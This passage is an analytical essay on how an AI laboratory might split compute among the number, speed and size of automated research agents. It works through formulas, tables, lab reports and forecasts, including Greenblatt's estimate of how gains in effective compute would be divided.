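Cheaper labor is a reason to move chips to experiments if labor and experiments are complements, but to move nearly everything to inference if they are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates therefore imply almost opposite budgets.

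The AI Futures Model assigns fixed percentages of compute to training, experiments and automated coding instead of optimizing the split. When a reader asked why, a co-author replied that they hadn't had time to look into it further and expected it to matter less than other things. They added that optimizing might have made the equations harder to solve, and that it wasn't clear what "optimal" should mean. For example, a laboratory that wants the best model by the end of the year should use all its compute for experiments at first and then switch all of it to training, but real laboratories don't work toward a single deadline.

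The author suggested checking the fixed percentages by calculating how many extra chips for experiments would make up for losing one chip for automated coding. In an optimal division the answer is always one, and the author was willing to bet that in the model it isn't.

### What laboratories report

*GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement of July 9, reports that coding inference's share of research compute grew 100-fold in the previous six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. OpenAI didn't publish the share itself, which could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

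The company's internal use of agent tokens grew about 22-fold over the same period. If the two figures covered the same work and total research compute didn't shrink, compute per token would have risen at least 4.5-fold. Larger or faster models could explain that rise, but the comparison is unreliable because the token count appears to include teams outside research. OpenAI cautions that these figures on their own do not measure research progress.

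We can't infer σ from the growth either. Better models can do tasks that earlier ones couldn't, so a lab may want more inference even if labor and experiments are strong complements.

"Research compute" also excludes the chips used to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about equally between R&D and serving its products. Any share of OpenAI's research compute would therefore be about half as large a share of its total compute.

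OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organization. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since records began in January 2025, but the company's compute had also grown a lot. OpenAI expects that compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

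TasteVal gives a more complete account of spending, but on a very small scale. A run with Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average. At most $100 of that paid for the chip that ran the experiments, so the AI agents accounted for at least 64% of the cost. Jaffe and Sherburn found in preliminary tests that better reuse of stored text could cut the cost of the model under test about fivefold without affecting its performance. Experiments on thousands of chips would reduce the agents' share much further, unless the agents also had to do far more thinking.

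## What does the best split look like when all three are chosen together?

A laboratory may be able to choose the number of copies, their speed and their size together without searching every combination. Under fairly simple assumptions, one condition fixes the best speed, another fixes the best size, and the remaining compute determines the number of copies. The worked example below shows how, by combining Erdil's simple model of inference speed with an invented capability curve. The example does not come from a published source.

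### One formula and two conditions

Let labor be

L = s · N^λ · q(m)

where q(m) is the work that one copy does at a given speed, relative to the smallest model that is useful for research. That model has m = 1 and q = 1. For larger models, assume

q(m) = 1 + k ln m

so that each doubling of size adds the same amount of work. With k = 2, a model twice the minimum size does 2.4 times the work, and one four times the minimum size does 3.8 times the work. The capability exponent γ is therefore not constant. It equals k at the smallest size and falls as the model grows:

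γ = k / (1 + k ln m)

A k of 2 lies between the two values of γ, 1.4 and 2.4, that Davidson and Houlden's estimates implied.

The condition for speed is the same as for a single model. The laboratory should speed up its copies until each token takes 3/(1 + 2λ) times the minimum compute. This formula does not include m or k.

The size condition is that γ should equal the threshold at which a larger model stops being worth its slower and fewer copies, which is (5 + 4λ)/9 in the simple model. Setting the two equal gives

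ln m = 9/(5 + 4λ) − 1/k

If the right-hand side is negative, the laboratory should use the smallest useful model. At λ = 0.6 and k = 2, the right-hand side is 1.216 − 0.5 = 0.716, so the best model is e^0.716, or about 2.05, times the minimum size.

### A budget of 1,000 chips

Suppose the smallest useful model has the dimensions of Llama 3 70B and the laboratory runs its researchers on 1,000 H100 chips. At λ = 0.6, the conditions above imply that the laboratory should use a model of about 143 billion parameters and run it on groups of about 11 chips, with each group holding one full model. Each group serves a batch of roughly 300 copies, each running at 97 tokens per second, about seven times human speed. The 1,000 chips are enough for 88 such groups, or 26,000 copies.

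| λ | Cost per token (times the minimum) | Best size (times the smallest) | Chips per group | Tokens per second, each copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 2.4 | 18 | 110 | 16,000 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 2.05 | 11 | 97 | 26,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 46 | 83,000 |

Raising λ from 0.4 to 0.9 increases the best number of copies fivefold but shrinks the best model size by only about a quarter. A laboratory that is unsure of λ can therefore choose a model size with much more confidence than a number of copies.

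The copy counts are too high for real research agents, because the calculation assumes short contexts and leaves out the caches that long contexts need. It also ignores the small correction of −1 in Erdil's communication term. With that included, the best split at λ = 0.6 is a model 1.99 times the minimum size, with 23,000 copies running at 115 tokens per second.

The best size depends a little on how much larger models slow down. The threshold above assumes that the number of layers grows as the cube root of the parameter count. Erdil uses the fourth root, which makes the shortest time per token grow as the square root of the parameter count. That rule fits Google's PaLM models well. Their best times per token were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. This is an eightfold increase, close to the 8.2-fold increase the rule predicts. With the fourth root, the threshold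 becomes (1 + λ)/2 and the best size rises from 2.05 to 2.1. With the milder slowdown in Erdil's full model, the best size is 2.4.

A model that is too small loses more labor than one that is too large by the same factor. At λ = 0.6, a model half the best size loses 24% of the labor, while a model twice the best size loses 11%. For speed, copies that were too fast wasted more than copies that were too slow. A laboratory that has to guess should therefore lean toward a model that is somewhat too large and copies that are somewhat too slow.

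### Ten times the chips

The budget appears in neither condition, so if λ stays constant, a laboratory that gets ten times as many chips should run ten times as many of the same groups, with the same model at the same speed.

New compute goes to copies, even though copies have the lowest exponent in the formula, because the laboratory has already raised speed and size to the point where one percent more compute spent on either adds as much labor as it would if spent on copies. Running ten times as many copies doesn't change that comparison. On the simple budget, where a is 1 at every speed, new compute went to speed instead, until it reached the hardware limit.

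If λ falls as copies multiply, the comparison does change. Greenblatt and Lifland's two exponents, 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 workers and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, suggest roughly how fast. On a log scale, the middle of the second range has about 16 times as many workers as the middle of the first, so λ falls by about 0.33 for every tenfold increase. On their figures, λ would fall to 0.6 at about 3,600 workers. The calculation here assumes that AI researchers coordinate better than people and that λ is still 0.6 at 26,000 copies, then falls at the same rate.

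| | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips, λ stays at 0.6 | 10,000 chips, λ falls | 10,000 chips, ceiling of 26,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 26,000 | 259,000 | 145,000 | 26,000 |
| Tokens per second, each copy | 97 | 97 | 111 | 100 |
| Size (times the smallest) | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Labor | 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Chips in use | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 |

When λ falls to 0.35, the best split is to run 5.6 times as many copies and spend 1.8 times as much compute on each, which makes the model 21% larger and each copy 14% faster. Even with this steep decline in λ, most of the new budget goes toward running more copies. Spending all of it on copies would still raise the laboratory's labor 2.7-fold, compared with 3.0-fold for the best split.

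If the drop from 0.7 to 0.3 happens suddenly at 4,000 copies, growth in the number of copies pauses there instead of slowing gradually. A laboratory that has just reached 4,000 copies should stay at that number until its budget has grown 2.6-fold. Over that period, it should make its model 35% larger and its copies 30% faster. After that, it should again use all additional compute to run more copies.

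The last column of the table applies Trammell's ceiling on the number of copies that can usefully work together. Under this ceiling, the laboratory can still make the model larger and spread it over more chips, but beyond 4,000 chips any further change slows the copies down more than it improves them. The other 6,000 chips add nothing to research labor, so the laboratory should use them for experiments, for training, or to look for ways to raise the ceiling.

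That result depends heavily on the assumed capability curve. If a larger model kept multiplying research at a constant rate above the threshold, the laboratory could run its largest model on the idle chips. The best size also keeps growing with the budget when a small model can't do some of the tasks, as in the calculation based on Tadepalli's formula.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time, again for 1,000 chips. If the speed exponent μ is below 1, the laboratory should stop speeding up its copies when the compute exponent a reaches μ/λ instead of 1/λ, and the size threshold becomes (5μ + 4λ)/9.

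| Assumption | Copies | Tokens per second | Size | Where a corner appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.6, μ = 1, k = 2 | 26,000 | 97 | 2.05 | None |
| Lower λ (0.4) | 16,000 | 110 | 2.4 | Top speed, when λ reaches 0 |
| Lower speed exponent (μ = 0.8) | 35,000 | 67 | 2.5 | Slowest efficient speed, when μ is at or below λ |
| Steeper capability returns (k = 4) | 23,000 | 85 | 2.6 | None (size stays below 3.4 for any k) |
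| Flatter capability returns (k = 1) | 32,000 | 129 | 1.2 | Smallest model, when k is at or below 0.82 |
| Constant γ of 1.4, largest model 10 times the smallest | 13,000 | 40 | 10 | Already at the largest model |
| Costlier speed (communication takes twice as long) | 41,000 | 61 | 2.05 | One chip per group, when delays are dozens of times longer |

Lowering λ by a third raises the speed by only 13%. The laboratory moves closer to the hardware's top speed, but it also chooses a larger model, which lowers that top speed.

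The speed exponent, μ, has a stronger effect. When μ is 0.8, copies spend a fifth of the research cycle waiting, and the best speed falls by almost a third. Some of the compute this frees goes to more copies, and some goes to a larger model, because a larger model's slowness matters less when speed matters less. So a laboratory with long experiments should use slower copies of a larger model, even if that model is no better at designing experiments.

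In the simple model, doubling the communication delay cuts the best speed by 37% but doesn't change the best size, because the delay slows AIs of every size by the same percentage. Real networks also have limited bandwidth, which the simple model ignores and which could favor smaller AIs.

The best split changes most with the shape of the capability curve. With k = 2, γ starts at 2 and falls to 0.82 at twice the minimum model size. If γ instead stayed at 1.4, the laboratory should use the largest model it has trained, with half as many copies at less than half the speed. A model of the minimum size is too small under both curves, but a model ten times that size is excellent if γ stays at 1.4 and wasteful if γ falls. The available estimates of γ cover too narrow a range of sizes to show which curve is right.

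### A forecast and an experiment

Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* is one of the few published choices of all three quantities for a stated budget.

| | First quarter of 2027 | Fourth quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised inference chips | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Copies | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens per second, each copy | 230 | 430 |
| Parameters | 10 trillion | 2 trillion |

The model shrinks because Dean expects better algorithms to fit more ability into fewer parameters. If we scale the best split in the worked example in the same way, a model one-fifth the size gives 2.0 times as many copies, each 2.4 times as fast. Using 2.5 times as many chips then raises the number of copies to about five times the original.

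Dean's forecast instead roughly doubles both copies and speed. Total output rises 3.7-fold, whereas the simple budget would allow 12.5-fold, because there are 2.5 times as many chips and each token needs a fifth of the arithmetic. Part of the gap could be the extra compute that higher speed requires, since the two rows fit a compute exponent a of about 2.9. But Dean derived the trade-off for a fixed model of 10 trillion parameters and calls the even preference for copies and speed a naive speculation, so the difference may not mean much. Dean expects a slight shift toward speed in 2028, when more copies bring smaller returns and new hardware comes into wide use, which is the same direction as in the falling-λ case.

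Experiments with coding agents come closer to finding the best split by testing. Samway and colleagues describe a team by its lead model, its worker model, the number of workers and the stage of work that the lead hands over. They look for the highest-scoring team within a given budget. Testing every combination would take too many benchmark runs, so they vary one choice at a time and keep the most efficient option before varying the next.

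In the worked example with a constant λ, that shortcut would work perfectly, because the best size is the same whatever the speed and the number of copies. It is riskier when λ depends on the number of copies or on the task, as it seems to in their results. With a strong lead agent, two cheap workers who explored the program and planned the work raised the score by 3.2% over a single agent, and sixteen raised it by 7.1%, an average of about 1.3 percentage points per doubling. Adding workers who wrote or checked code helped only up to a team of four, and scores were slightly lower with sixteen.

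Extra code writers split the program into more pieces, which the lead then had to fit together. They rarely edited the same file, so conflicting edits don't explain the plateau. Extra planners brought back new information about how the program behaved. A laboratory with more compute could therefore have reached the plateau in one kind of work and still be far below it in another, and should add copies only where they still find something new.

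The lead's ability affected the score more than the number of workers did. With the same cheap workers, replacing the cheapest lead with the middle model raised the score by 20.9%, and replacing the middle model with the strongest raised it by another 15.4%. Samway and colleagues did not vary how fast the models ran, but they did record how long teams took. On these tasks, using more copies produced a better program but took longer, with the all-strong teams needing between 1.4 and 3.8 times as long as a single agent.

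### Better algorithms instead of more chips

So far the new compute has come from new chips. A laboratory can also gain effective compute by improving its algorithms, and in that case a different mix may be best. Redwood Research published an estimate of this mix by Ryan Greenblatt in June 2025. It applies to a laboratory that has already automated its research and whose AI systems are about as good as the best humans. For every tenfold gain in effective compute, Greenblatt expects

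- 3 times as many copies
- 1.25 times the speed
- 1.2 standard deviations more ability, measured among people in the same profession.

If the laboratory put all its effort into ability, Greenblatt would expect 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations instead of 1.2. Giving up the additional copies and speed would therefore add only 0.1 to 0.2 of a standard deviation.

At λ = 0.6, three times the copies and 1.25 times the speed multiply labor by 3^0.6 × 1.25, or about 2.4. The all-ability choice does as well only if an extra 0.2 of a standard deviation also multiplies labor by at least 2.4. A full standard deviation would then have to multiply labor by at least 2.4^5, or about 80. If the all-ability choice adds only 0.1 of a standard deviation, a full standard deviation would have to multiply labor by about 6,800.

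Other estimates are far lower. In Davidson's example, one standard deviation was worth three times as many researchers, which at λ = 0.6 multiplies labor by 1.9. The required figure falls with λ. It is about 27 at λ = 0.4, and if additional copies were useless, the added ability would only have to outweigh the extra speed, so 3 would be enough. But on these numbers, a laboratory should give up faster copies that need less compute for a little more ability only if it were at or near a hard ceiling on the number of useful copies.

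The estimate of 1.2 standard deviations is a judgment based on four comparisons.

| Comparison | Standard deviations per tenfold effective compute |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams that people take | about 1 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 on programming and mathematics contests | about 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, during its training | 2 to 4 |
| Brain size and IQ in humans | 2 to 6 |

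On the exams, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by between 0.5 standard deviations (the SAT) and 1.9 (AP calculus), with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. The brain comparison relies on the finding that people whose brains are one standard deviation larger, or about 12% by volume, score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in volume is about 20 successive increases of 12%, which would add 6 standard deviations of IQ. Greenblatt lists several reasons this estimate could be too high. For example, a model with ten times the training compute has only about three times the parameters, and people with larger brains may also be healthier in other ways.

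In the Go comparison, the program went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best while its training time less than tripled. But progress can look faster within one training run than between separately trained models, and the program also searched through possible moves as it played.

In Redwood Research's essay, Greenblatt gives the language models more weight than the other two, which seems right because the goal is to predict their progress. But exams and contests have known answers, and none of the four comparisons measures research. One standard deviation on the SAT may be worth more or less than one standard deviation among AI researchers.

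Greenblatt's median forecast is that effective compute grows a millionfold in the first year of fully automated research. Over that year, the laboratory in the essay goes from 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed to 20 million at 200 times, and its models gain 7.2 standard deviations in ability. At λ = 0.6, the thousandfold increase in copies multiplies labor by 63 and the increase in speed multiplies it by 4. The gain in ability multiplies it by about 115 if each standard deviation multiplies labor by 1.9. At λ = 0.3, the extra copies multiply labor by only 8. Greenblatt cautions that returns to ability could fall sharply not far above the human range, even if they are high within it.

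Greenblatt's mix is a larger improvement than a simple conversion would give. Suppose a tenfold gain in effective compute lets a model match an older one with √10, or 3.2, times as many parameters. If the laboratory uses the whole gain to shrink its model, the same chips can produce 3.2 times as many tokens of the same quality. The mix has 3 × 1.25, or 3.75, times as much thinking, and the thinking is also better. The difference comes from advances that let models run faster or on less compute without making them more capable, which is also why giving up the extra copies and speed would add so little ability.

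New chips don't bring this kind of bonus, and Greenblatt expects less benefit from spreading the gains when the extra compute comes from them. A laboratory that has bought ten times as many chips shouldn't rely on the split of three times the copies and 1.25 times the speed.

In the worked example, which uses a logarithmic capability curve, the laboratory would do best to use better algorithms to shrink the model by the full factor of 3.2 while keeping its ability the same. It could then run 1.7 times as many copies, each 1.9 times as fast. If γ were instead constant and above the threshold, the laboratory would do best to keep its largest model at full size and use the whole gain to increase its ability. Greenblatt's mix lies between these two choices.

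Greenblatt also gives two practical reasons for running more copies even when ability is so valuable. First, some work gains more from many parallel attempts than from greater intelligence, so the laboratory would want both its best model and, for this work, a weaker one that needs less compute. Second, a laboratory that wants to train several generations of models within a year has to shorten each training run, and shorter runs favor smaller and faster models.
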